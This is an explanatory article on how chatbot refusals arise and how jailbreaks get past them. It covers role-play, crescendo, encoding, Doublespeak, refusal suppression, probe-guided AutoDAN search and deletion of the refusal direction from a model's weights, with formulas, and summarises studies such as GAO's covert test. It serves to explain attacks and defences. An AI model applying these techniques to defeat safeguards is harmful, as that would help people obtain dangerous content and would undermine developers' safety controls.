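# Jailbreaks that exploit refusals, and whether chatbots can block public figures' names

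## Which part of a chatbot refuses, and how?

Most refusals by AI chatbots are deliberate, because companies do not want their chatbots to write malware or explain how to build weapons. Others are mistakes, where a harmless question resembles a harmful one. A few are odd, such as when OpenAI's ChatGPT broke off its replies in late 2024 as it was about to write certain people's names. Users have looked for ways around refusals since the first chatbots appeared. A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make an AI system produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

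A chatbot looks like a single speaker to the user, though it runs several programs one after another, and nearly any of them can end the reply. The word *refusal* covers all of these outcomes. Anyone trying to get past a refusal, or to fix a mistaken one, needs to know which program caused it, because a change that gets a reply past one program may make no difference to the next.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

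A chatbot is built around a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, the system picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for developers who build on its Gemini models, explains that this continues until the model reaches a natural stopping point, the reply hits a length limit, or a filter stops it.

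The model's own refusals come from safety training. After a model has learned to write, its developer trains it further on which requests to answer and which to decline. The model has no separate "refusal program" and writes a refusal token by token, just as it would write a recipe. This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in an in-house set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves roughly one request in twelve for some other layer to catch. What the model refuses can also depend on the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from people OpenAI has flagged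 as potentially high risk.

The system prompt contains instructions that the business running the chatbot places before the user's first message. A garden shop might use it to tell the model to discuss only plants. Users usually don't see it. The model receives these instructions as text, like the rest of its input, and follows them because it was trained to.

Safety classifiers are separate models that check a chatbot's input or output and can stop the response. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and its *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that check both the prompt and the reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, grading each on four levels from safe to high. Google's configurable filters score the probability and severity of harm separately. These filters sit outside the model and do not change how it behaves. Google notes that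 the model gets no feedback when a filter blocks its reply.

A blocklist is much cruder. It stops or alters a response when a literal word or name on the list appears. Microsoft lets customers add their own lists of terms, or of patterns that match many spellings at once. When a blocklist stops a response, Google returns a different code than when a safety classifier does. Blocklists match words regardless of meaning, so a word in a warning counts the same as it would in a threat.

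The app, a web page or phone program, surrounds all of this. It sends the user's message along with any files or search results that belong with it, and controls what appears on the screen when a response comes back.

### One harmless request, several places to stop

Suppose a customer asks the garden shop's chatbot, "Which of your houseplants are poisonous to cats, and what should I buy instead?" The question is harmless, but it contains the word "poisonous".

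The input classifier checks the customer's question first. If it scores the question as dangerous, the question may never reach the model, since Google describes filters that block prompts at this stage. The customer then sees whatever the shop's app shows in such cases, perhaps a grey box with "Sorry, something went wrong."

If the question gets through, the model may still decline it. Its safety training may lead it to avoid questions about poisons, or the system prompt may rule out veterinary advice. The customer then reads a polite sentence or two suggesting a call to the vet, which the app can't easily distinguish from a real answer. Google says that when one of its image models itself refuses a request, it usually replies in text, and the response carries the same "stop" code as any finished reply.

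The model may instead start to answer properly, naming lilies and then sago palms, before an output classifier flags the list of poisonous plants and stops the reply. The customer then gets only half the list. Even if the classifiers allow the whole answer, a blocklist can still cut it off. For example, if the shop has blocked the name of a rival, the invented firm Fernwell, a reply recommending Fernwell's cat-safe ferns stops when it reaches the name.

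Software that talks to a model directly does so through an API (application programming interface), and there these endings look quite different from one another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out three of them in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*:

- A classifier intervenes while the reply is under way. The response ends with the stop reason "refusal".
- The input fails a validation check, which includes a check for copyright. The API returns an error with the code 400.
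- The model itself refuses. The API returns ordinary text.

Validation errors can be unrelated to danger. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives examples in which a developer's program returns a tool's results in the wrong order and gets a 400 error. A classifier's refusal arrives with the code 200, which on the web means success. Anthropic treats errors as failures to process a request, and it counts a refused request as one the system processed and declined. Microsoft instead returns a 400 error when its filter rejects a prompt.

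| What happened | Claude API | Azure OpenAI | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier stopped the prompt | Success (200), stop reason "refusal", no text | Error (400) | No answer, and a note that the prompt was blocked |
| A classifier stopped the reply part-way | Success (200), stop reason "refusal", perhaps with partial text | Success (200), finish reason "content_filter" | Finish reason "SAFETY", text cleared |
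| The model declined in its own words | Ordinary text | Ordinary text | Ordinary text |

Anthropic warns that developers who count only errors will miss every classifier refusal from Claude. On any of these services, counting only filter codes will miss the refusals that the model wrote itself.

### Why half an answer can appear

Most chatbots stream their replies, so the text appears while the model is still producing it. Users like this because they don't have to wait. But streaming makes classification harder, because the classifier has to judge a reply before it is finished, and a sentence that looks fine after ten words may not look fine after thirty.

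*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" used by Anthropic's researchers. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply as the model writes it, reading each batch of tokens together with the conversation that led to it. The earlier design used one classifier for the prompt and another that saw only the reply, but a reply can look innocent without the question. If a user and a model have agreed to call some chemical "flour", for example, a classifier needs to see the whole exchange to recognize what they are discussing.

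Reading everything twice costs money, so the researchers then put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. The cheap one screens all traffic. In one version about 10% of exchanges went on to the second, more accurate classifier, and because a flag at the first stage meant only a closer look, the first stage could afford to be jumpy. A later version dropped the separate first-stage model and used a *linear probe*, a small formula that works on activations, the numbers the chatbot's model has already computed in order to write. In its simplest form the probe calculates, at each token,

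*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. One stray token can produce a freakishly high score. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a run of consecutive tokens, so that the probe learns to call content harmful only when the evidence persists.

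Developers can choose whether users see a chatbot's text before or after the classifier checks it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes both options. By default, the service holds back each chunk of text until it passes the check, so the reply arrives in bursts. In "asynchronous" mode, the text appears immediately while the check runs. Microsoft guarantees a stop signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, but the user may have read it by then. Microsoft tells developers who choose this mode to build apps that can remove text already on display. Amazon's cloud service offers the same two modes, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also describes a delay in the safer mode while the scan finishes.

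With Claude, a refusal can likewise come before any output or partway through it. The stop reason is empty when a stream opens and arrives only in a later message, so an app that displays text as it arrives may already have shown part of a reply when the refusal is reported. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* instructs developers to treat this partial text as incomplete and discard it. Presumably some do and some don't, which is why one chatbot leaves a broken sentence on the screen while another replaces the reply with an apology.

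A refused message can cause more refusals later in the chat. A model has no memory of a chat between turns, so the app normally sends the whole conversation again each time. If the refused message is still included, the classifier checks it again. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase that turn, or to clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. In the garden shop, a customer who follows up with a question about watering could get a second refusal because of the earlier message about cats.

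### Attacks and errors

Jailbreaks come from the user, and Microsoft calls them "user prompt attacks" in its filter documentation. They include attempts to make a model break the rules in its system prompt or those it learned in training. For example, a user might ask the garden shop's assistant to play a character with no rules, hoping the character will say what the assistant won't. A *universal* jailbreak is a single method that removes a system's safeguards across most requests.

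*Prompt injection* changes what a model does by planting text in material it reads, such as a web page or file. For example, a seller might hide an instruction on a product page for any AI shopping assistant to rank that product first. The user has done nothing wrong in this case and may be the victim. Microsoft calls these "indirect attacks" and uses a separate detector to look for them.

Safeguards also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. A *false positive* is a harmless request or response that a safeguard blocks, like the question about cats. A *false negative* is a harmful one that it lets through, such as a bullying message whose author misspelled the insults. For a given classifier, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Google lets developers choose whether its filter blocks content that scores low or above, medium or above, or only high, and each stricter setting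 blocks more bullying but also more harmless questions. A false negative can also happen because the filter didn't run. Microsoft says that if its filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the developer has to check the response for an error message to find out.

### Fallback, and why the app and the API differ

Instead of refusing a flagged request, a system may now send it to a less capable model, which is called *fallback*. For example, a security tester who asks Claude Opus 5.5 for help with a penetration test may get the answer from the older Opus 4.8. The reasoning is that the older model's answer can do less damage. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company outright blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, rather than using fallback.

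Only a classifier can trigger a fallback to a second model. If the first model refuses in its own words, the refusal stands because the software treats it as a finished answer. When the classifier fires mid-stream and the developer has set up fallback on Anthropic's servers, the second model continues from the partial text in the same stream, with a marker where it takes over. If the app isn't streaming, the partial text is discarded and the second model starts over. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic sends requests in that conversation directly to the second model, to avoid paying for another very likely refusal.

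Whether a user sees any of this depends on how they reach the model. In Anthropic's own apps, switching to another model is on by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a notice that the model has changed and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. If a user turns switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to another model manually. Through the API, the same flag produces only a refusal unless the developer has set up switching.

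Fallback is one of several settings that can differ between a chatbot's app and its API. An app comes with its own system prompt, while a developer using the API writes a different one or none. The app may also add material that the user never typed. Anthropic says its checks cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, any of which can trigger a block. Filter strictness varies too. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, Google leaves the configurable filters off unless the developer turns them on, but its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information always run. When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task by GPT-6 Astra, people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, whereas OpenAI says the task stops in the API.

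These settings can change the results greatly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Vals AI, one of the outside testers of Claude Fable 5, scored the model in two ways. Vals AI first ran it with fallback enabled, so that Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that Fable 5's classifiers refused. It then calculated a second score that counted each of those refusals as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 93.18% with the first method to 55.56% with the second, and its rank fell from 2nd to 94th.

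## How do the common jailbreaks work?

Many of today's jailbreaks are variations on ideas that were already public in 2023. That year, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt published *Jailbroken*, which sorted the attacks of the time by why they worked. It named two causes, and most newer attacks still fit under one or both.

The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and for most requests these goals are compatible. An attacker looks for a request where they conflict, so that refusing would mean breaking off a pattern or ignoring an instruction that the model has been heavily trained to follow.

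The second is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns language from a wide range of text, including computer code, rare languages and internet slang, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore read and answer some inputs that barely resemble anything it learned to refuse.

Suppose a magicians' society runs a chatbot that its developer trained never to reveal how a trick works. If a user asks how the vanishing coin works, it refuses. Each attack below is a way to get the secret anyway.

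### Attacks that set a model's goals against each other

In a role-play attack, the user asks for a story in which a retired conjuror, who no longer cares about the society's rules, teaches an apprentice the vanishing coin. The model has had plenty of training in writing consistent characters, and a refusal would spoil the scene. An input filter may miss the attack because most requests for fiction are innocent. A classifier that checks the reply for the method, regardless of which character explains it, can still stop the attack. Developers can also add role-play requests to the safety training.

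A user can attempt a jailbreak without a story by falsely claiming a legitimate purpose. For example, the user might claim to be a theatre's safety inspector who needs to know what a conjuror has hidden up his sleeve. Nothing in the message is wrong in itself, and answering might be right if the claim were true. Neither the model nor a filter can check a job title from text alone. One defence is to ignore the stated reason and judge only what the answer would let someone do, but this also turns away real inspectors. The other is to verify identities outside the chat.

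A third family of jailbreaks fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant explains one trick after another, then puts the real question at the end. Several pages of helpful answers make another helpful answer more likely, and the model cannot check them against a memory of its real replies. A filter looking for dangerous questions may miss the one at the end of a long transcript. Developers can train the model to ignore replies that a user has pasted in, and train an input classifier to recognize the repetitive format.

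Attackers can also aim at the refusal itself, for instance by dictating the reply's opening words or forbidding the usual phrases of apology.

Gradual escalation, which security researchers often call "crescendo", spreads the request over several turns. The user starts with the history of stage magic, moves on to why audiences look at the wrong hand, and then asks what the other hand is doing. No single message asks for the secret. Each reply becomes part of the text that the next one has to fit, so a refusal would fit poorly after five friendly answers. A filter that scores messages one at a time finds only mild questions. The obvious defence is to score the whole conversation, as Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier does, but someone still has to decide at what point in the escalation the conversation should stop.

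### Inputs that safety training did not cover

Encoding is the simplest example of mismatched generalisation. A user might write the question in a cipher, in Base64 (a standard way of turning any data into letters and digits), or with symbols in place of similar-looking letters. A keyword filter won't recognise the disguised words, but the model can often decode them because its initial training included plenty of encoded text. Translating the question into a language with few speakers online works similarly, because the model may know the language well enough to answer but have been trained on few refusals in it.

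This attack works only on models that can decode the message, so models can become more vulnerable as they improve. Wei and his co-authors concluded that safeguards need to be as capable as the models they protect. A system can decode or translate the input before checking it, or use a classifier that handles as many languages and codes as the chatbot does.

A newer attack gives an innocent word a forbidden meaning. Yona, Sarid and colleagues call their version Doublespeak (*In-Context Representation Hijacking*, 2025). In the magicians' case, the attacker would write some sentences about magic tricks, replacing "trick" with "teapot", and then ask how the teapot with the coin works. The question looks strange but harmless, and the model works out from the earlier sentences what "teapot" means.

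A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and its internal activations for that token change from one layer to the next. For their explanation, Yona and colleagues used two tools to translate these activations back into words. The logit lens converts the activations at a given layer directly into the vocabulary word they most resemble. Patchscopes copies an activation into a separate prompt and lets the model continue the text from there. Patchscopes showed that, in a Llama model with 32 layers, the substitute word kept its ordinary meaning in the early layers and took on the harmful one in the later layers.

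Earlier researchers had found that they could best control this model's refusals through a single direction in its activations at layer 12. At that layer, the substitute word still looked innocent, so Yona and colleagues suspect that the model checks for danger too early. They compare this to a software bug in which a program checks a file, then opens it after someone has swapped it.

That account is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The Patchscopes averages come from 29 requests, all chosen because the attack had worked on them, so they can't show whether the meaning shifts just as late when the attack fails. The researchers also suggest that the word may carry a mixture of both meanings, with enough of the harmful one to shape the answer but too little to trigger a refusal. This explanation better fits one of their results. With the largest Gemma 3 model, a single example sentence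 was enough to draw harmful answers, while further examples made the model refuse more often.

The attack had a 74% success rate on Llama 3.3 70B with one sentence of context. This figure averages grades for how specific and convincing the answers were, with refusals counted as zero, so it isn't the share of attempts that worked. The commercial models in the study, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. As a defence, Yona and colleagues recommend tracking the text's meaning through all of a model's layers. A classifier that reads the reply alongside the prompt could also catch the attack, because a description of hiding a coin in the palm is recognizable even if the text keeps calling the coin a teapot.

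Optimised strings come from a search by computer, with no need for a clever idea about language. The attacker adds a string *s* to the request *x* and looks for the version of *s* that minimises

*L*(*s*) = −log *P*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

where *y* is the beginning of a reply that complies. A lower value of *L* means that the model is more likely to start by agreeing. With a copy of the model, the attacker can calculate which changes to the string should lower *L*, try them, keep the best and repeat. The result often looks like gibberish to a person, and a filter can catch it by measuring how improbable the text is. Other programs start from readable prompts and breed variations on them, and their output looks far less suspicious.

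These strings fit both of Wei's causes, since they look unlike anything in the safety training and are designed to make the model open with agreement, which it then tends to continue. Gradual escalation is hard to assign to just one cause for much the same reason.

### Why one detector doesn't catch them all

Kirch, Field and Casper, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether all these attacks disturb a model in the same way, which would let a developer look for that one disturbance. They built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, ran them on Google's small open model Gemma-7B-IT, and used an automatic grader to decide which ones had worked.

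Most of the methods did badly. The median success rate was 4%, and only nine methods reached 10%:

| What the attack did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Put five invented dialogues before the question | 83% |
| Created a persona to override the instructions | 66% |
| Asked for a remorseless character who ignores company policy | 25% |
| Evolved a prompt from handwritten ones | 23% |
| Framed the material as an encyclopedia article | 19% |
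| Dictated the opening of the reply | 18% |
| Demanded an answer in a rigid data format | 17% |
| Replaced letters with similar symbols | 16% |
| Optimised a string with the model's own gradients | 10% |

The researchers then trained a linear probe, like the one Cunningham and colleagues use, to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's activations on the prompt alone. The probe was right 93% of the time on attack methods from its training data. When the researchers left one method out of training and tested the probe on it, accuracy fell to 64% on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy of a more complex, nonlinear probe fell from 87% to 59%. The probes did worse than guessing on some of the unseen methods.

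Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods work through different features of the prompt, and that many of these features are nonlinear, meaning that a weighted sum of activations doesn't capture them. The evidence for nonlinearity comes from an experiment in which they altered the activations while the model was running. Pushing the activations toward what the linear probe associated with success raised harmful compliance from 17% to 26%, while using the nonlinear probe raised it to 74%. Pushing the other way lowered compliance to 12% with the linear probe and 6% with the nonlinear one. The probes' accuracy scores alone don't support the claim of nonlinearity, since the linear probe beat the nonlinear one on both tests.

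So a detector that scores well on last year's jailbreaks may be almost useless against a new family. The researchers tested only one small model from 2024 and read its activations at a single, arbitrarily chosen layer. A company with far more attacks to train on may get a detector that transfers better. But the result is a good reason not to rely on input checks alone. Checking the answer can work against a disguise nobody has seen before, because the answer has to be useful to the attacker however they disguise the question. It isn't a complete solution, because an attacker can ask for the answer in code as well.

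### The US government's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tried several of these techniques on commercial chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, covers Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used platforms that April. The investigators wrote two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy, and randomly assigned two platforms to each.

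Safeguards on all four platforms reacted at first, for instance by refusing. GAO's investigators bypassed them every time and got an attack plan from each platform in under 12 hours. GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which platform produced which plan. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the techniques in the report: role-play, encoding, harmful requests disguised as legitimate ones, and crescendo. None of these was new in 2026. Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash were the models tested, in the consumer versions available that spring.

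Some of the safeguards acted too late, after the investigators had already received the text. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two platforms deleted parts of the chat history, though the auditors couldn't tell whether that was a safety measure or a fault. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* adds that these were the two platforms in the grid scenario.

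The auditors called the plans "largely viable" after consulting experts, doing their own research and visiting sites. They changed some of the checks for safety and did not test every instruction. Some of the material was wrong, including maps and one proposed date. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together.

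The companies criticized the test's design on several grounds. Anthropic objected that the test could not measure "uplift", the extra help that the AI gives, because it had no comparison with what someone could have found without a chatbot. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. It also accepted Anthropic's points that the test captured one moment, had too few trials for statistical significance and could not rank the platforms. The results therefore can't establish a failure rate, but these limits do little to weaken the main finding, because one success on each platform is enough to show that its safeguards could fail.

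Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to an Associated Press story, WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports OpenAI's position, stated in a letter, that its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. The problem is hard to fix because this rule helps a liar who can convincingly describe an engineer's job as much as it helps an honest engineer with a good reason to ask.

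OpenAI also complained that the report didn't always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. The company reran the requests behind 325 responses on the newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that OpenAI had found three responses that fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. The report includes no outside verification of these results. Even if OpenAI is right, the rerun shows only that the old prompts no longer work, and the investigators had already met refusals in the spring and tried something else.

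Google said the test used earlier models and that it keeps improving its models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had strengthened every layer of its system since the test. It also said it moderates accounts differently and treats paid US accounts, which the investigators used, as lower risk than free or foreign ones. An attacker can easily buy a subscription, though the policy may be a sensible way to spare paying customers needless refusals.

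Kevin Walsh of GAO described a meeting in which one company went through more than 300 of the agency's prompts. The company's chatbot had given benign answers to about a third, refused a third, and redirected a third toward something less harmful. Walsh replied that his team had still obtained the information it wanted.

An earlier GAO overview lists defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: training with human feedback, filtering users' instructions, and using a separate AI model to detect attacks. The first works inside the chatbot's model and the other two work outside it, so one can fail without the others failing. Anthropic told the investigators that it designs its safeguards assuming that any single one can be defeated.

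### What persistence adds

Companies and researchers often measure a model's safety by sending it one harmful prompt at a time and counting how many succeed. Conley and Chang, who work at the networking company Cisco, argue in *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026) that this misses too much. Their report compares single prompts with attacks over several turns on the same models.

Cisco's team tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It used roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks across more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. After a refusal, the simulated attackers rephrased their requests, built up context, adopted personas and escalated slowly, as real attackers do.

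SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gives jailbreak success rates of 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts, depending on the model, and 7.9% to 88.3% over several turns. The two tests also ranked the models differently, so a buyer who picked the safest model by single prompts could end up with one that is vulnerable in conversation. But for three of Amazon's small Nova models, single prompts succeeded more than three times as often as conversations, which is a reason to run both tests.

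An earlier Cisco study found the same range of weakness in eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Success rates for multi-turn attacks ranged from 25.86% against a small Google model to nearly 93% against the most vulnerable, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

Even the lowest multi-turn figure for the closed models isn't very comforting, because an attacker can start again. If each conversation had a 7.9% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in thirty conversations. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts at the same request are not independent and a company may ban the account before the thirtieth. Account bans matter because they reduce the number of tries.

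In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the same Cisco team had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on biological weapons within five turns, by gradually steering conversations around the models' restrictions. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* relays that account, along with Amy Chang's view that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user. The Journal also found that OpenAI's own tests had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could draw out increasingly dangerous biological guidance.

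Some coverage made the July finding sound more precise than it was. The headline of *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) puts an 88% success rate beside the bioweapons story. That number appears to be the highest multi-turn rate from the May report, measured across all kinds of attacks on the weakest of 15 models.

### How serious is a given jailbreak?

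A jailbreak's success rate doesn't measure what the attacker gained. A trick that makes a chatbot swear every time is less serious than one that produces accurate weapons advice one time in twenty. This matters when an outsider reports a jailbreak and the company has to decide how quickly to act.

At the moment, the company largely decides that alone. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that even with his contacts, developers dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix and don't promise to act. Disputes are harder to settle when the company can't repeat the attack. Anthropic told the government's investigators that it couldn't verify their results and asked for the additional detail it needed to reproduce them.

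The security industry has a shared measure for ordinary software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It scores each flaw from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage that would cause. In June 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity framework for jailbreaks when it brought back Claude Fable 5 after a suspension over export controls. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes the framework as a proposal for the whole industry and discusses what its designers can learn from two decades of scoring software flaws.

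A software flaw usually has a definite cause that a programmer can find and fix permanently, whereas a jailbreak may work on one attempt in five, stop working after an update and work again when someone changes a few words. A score for jailbreaks would have to reflect how reliably a method works, how many kinds of request it unlocks and how dangerous the answers are. A universal jailbreak would therefore rank as worse than a prompt that extracts one fact, even if both succeed equally often.

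FAR.AI instead estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models this way under identical conditions. Even if every model can eventually be jailbroken, these estimates let a buyer distinguish a model that can be jailbroken in an afternoon from one that takes weeks of skilled work.

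## How can a model's own refusals help an attacker get past them?

When a chatbot declines a request in its own words, it usually begins with one of a few stock phrases, such as an apology or "I can't help with that". Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a list of just 23 such openings in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*. The activations inside a model also follow a recognisable pattern when it is about to refuse.

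Consistent refusals are easy for users to understand and for developers to count, but they also give an attacker something definite to forbid, measure, delete or train around. Anyone with a chat window can tell the model not to use a refusal phrase. Deleting the internal pattern behind refusals requires a copy of the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, which developers publish only for open-weight models.

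### Forbidding the usual words

Suppose a user asks the magicians' society's chatbot how the vanishing coin works and adds style rules that forbid apologies, warnings, and words common in refusals. The rules don't mention magic. Wei and colleagues named this attack *refusal suppression* in 2023 and gave it as an example of competing objectives.

The attack targets the first few tokens of the reply. For a forbidden question, most of the probability for the first token normally goes to words that begin a refusal. Because the model is trained to follow instructions, it lowers the probability of tokens that the attacker's rules exclude, which raises the probability of the others. Suppose refusal openings start with 95% of the probability and answers with 5%. If the rules cut the weight of the refusals to a twentieth, the two become about equally likely. Once the model has begun an answer with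 words such as "The coin", its training on ordinary text favors continuing, since few writers start an explanation and then abruptly decline to give it.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of the rules mattered by reversing them, for instance by telling GPT-4 to consider apologising. GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answer to any prompt in their dataset, so a long list of instructions isn't enough by itself to confuse the model. They also describe a version of the attack that never mentions refusals but bans long words, which makes the model's usual professional style of refusing unlikely.

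The attack still has some effect on later models. Guo and colleagues ran it as a comparison for their own method and measured the share of replies that a judge model labelled safe. On a test called AdvBench, that share fell from 96% to 79% for Llama 3.3 70B and from almost 100% to 92% for Gemma 2 27B. The drops were larger on Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request. There, the share fell from 93% to 34% for Llama and from 87% to 42% for Gemma. Testing only on AdvBench would therefore make the problem look fairly small.

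One defence is to teach the model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) traces the weakness to safety-training data in which refusals come at the start of the reply, so the model gets little practice at stopping partway through. Developers can add training examples that begin as a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. An output classifier can also help, as it does against role-play.

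### Using refusals to guide a search

A program that can make thousands of attempts can use refusals to learn which ones failed. But when nearly every early attempt fails, refusals don't show which came closest to working. AutoDAN, one of the programs that generate variations on a readable, handwritten prompt, scores each variant by how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing. It creates variants by swapping synonyms and reordering sentences, then keeps those with the highest scores. It has to run every variant through the whole model to calculate its score.

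Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, found that the program can stop much earlier. They trained probes on almost 10,000 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. Another model rewrote prompts of each kind in the style of the other, so that the probes couldn't just learn to recognise a sinister tone. The best probes in the first half of each model's layers correctly classified more than 99% of unseen prompts. These probes used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

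The researchers then replaced AutoDAN's score with

*F*(*p*) = −*P*(refusal | *h*(*p*))

where *h*(*p*) is the list of activations that prompt *p* produces at a chosen layer. The program runs each candidate only as far as that layer and favours those with the lowest predicted chance of refusal. The full model answers only the best candidates, and a judge model decides whether any of them has worked.

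| Model | Handwritten prompt alone | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with a probe | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 100% | 100% | 0.69 s, down to 0.36 s |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 87% | 96% | 0.80 s, down to 0.32 s |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0% | 89% | 82% | 17.44 s, down to 4.79 s |

The largest saving, 72%, is on the 27B model, where the attack also succeeds somewhat less often. This saving is per round, and the number of rounds AutoDAN needs varies a lot between runs.

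On the two small models, the probe may have contributed very little. Collu and colleagues reversed its score, so that the program kept the prompts *most* likely to meet a refusal. The attack still succeeded between 89% and 99% of the time, so random rewording was apparently enough. They ran this check only on the small models. For the 27B model, the evidence that the probe guides the search comes from comparing layers. The attack succeeded at most 32% of the time with a probe at the first layer, and up to 82% with one at the tenth.

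The method reads activations, so the attacker needs a model running on their own hardware, but they can then use the finished prompts on other models. Prompts that the program evolved on the 4B Qwen model, with a probe at the tenth layer, worked on Llama 81% of the time, compared with 61% for ordinary AutoDAN. On the 27B model, they worked 36% of the time, compared with 15% for AutoDAN. Every target was an open model, so these figures don't measure how well the prompts would work against a commercial chatbot with classifiers around it.

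Someone with only a chat window can run a cruder search based on the replies. Rate limits and account bans slow this attacker, but they don't affect a search on a private machine. Collu and colleagues suggest using the same signal for defence, either to detect jailbreaks early, much as Anthropic's linear probe does, or to generate them efficiently for safety training.

### Deleting the refusal direction

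An attacker who has a model's weights doesn't need a clever prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that they could turn a model's refusals off and on by changing one component of its activations.

The activations that they changed belong to the *residual stream*, a running list for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, took the average activation for each set, and subtracted one from the other:

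*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)

The result is an arrow from the average harmless point to the average harmful one. They calculated one at every layer for each of the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. They tested these arrows on fresh prompts and chose as the model's *refusal direction* the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else.

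To remove it, they shrank or stretched *r* to length 1, written *r̂*, and replaced every activation *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − *r̂*(*r̂*ᵀ*x*)

Here *r̂*ᵀ*x* is how far *x* extends along the refusal direction. The formula subtracts that part of *x* and leaves the rest unchanged. On a map, if *r̂* points east and *x* is 3 miles east and 4 miles north, then *x*′ is 4 miles due north.

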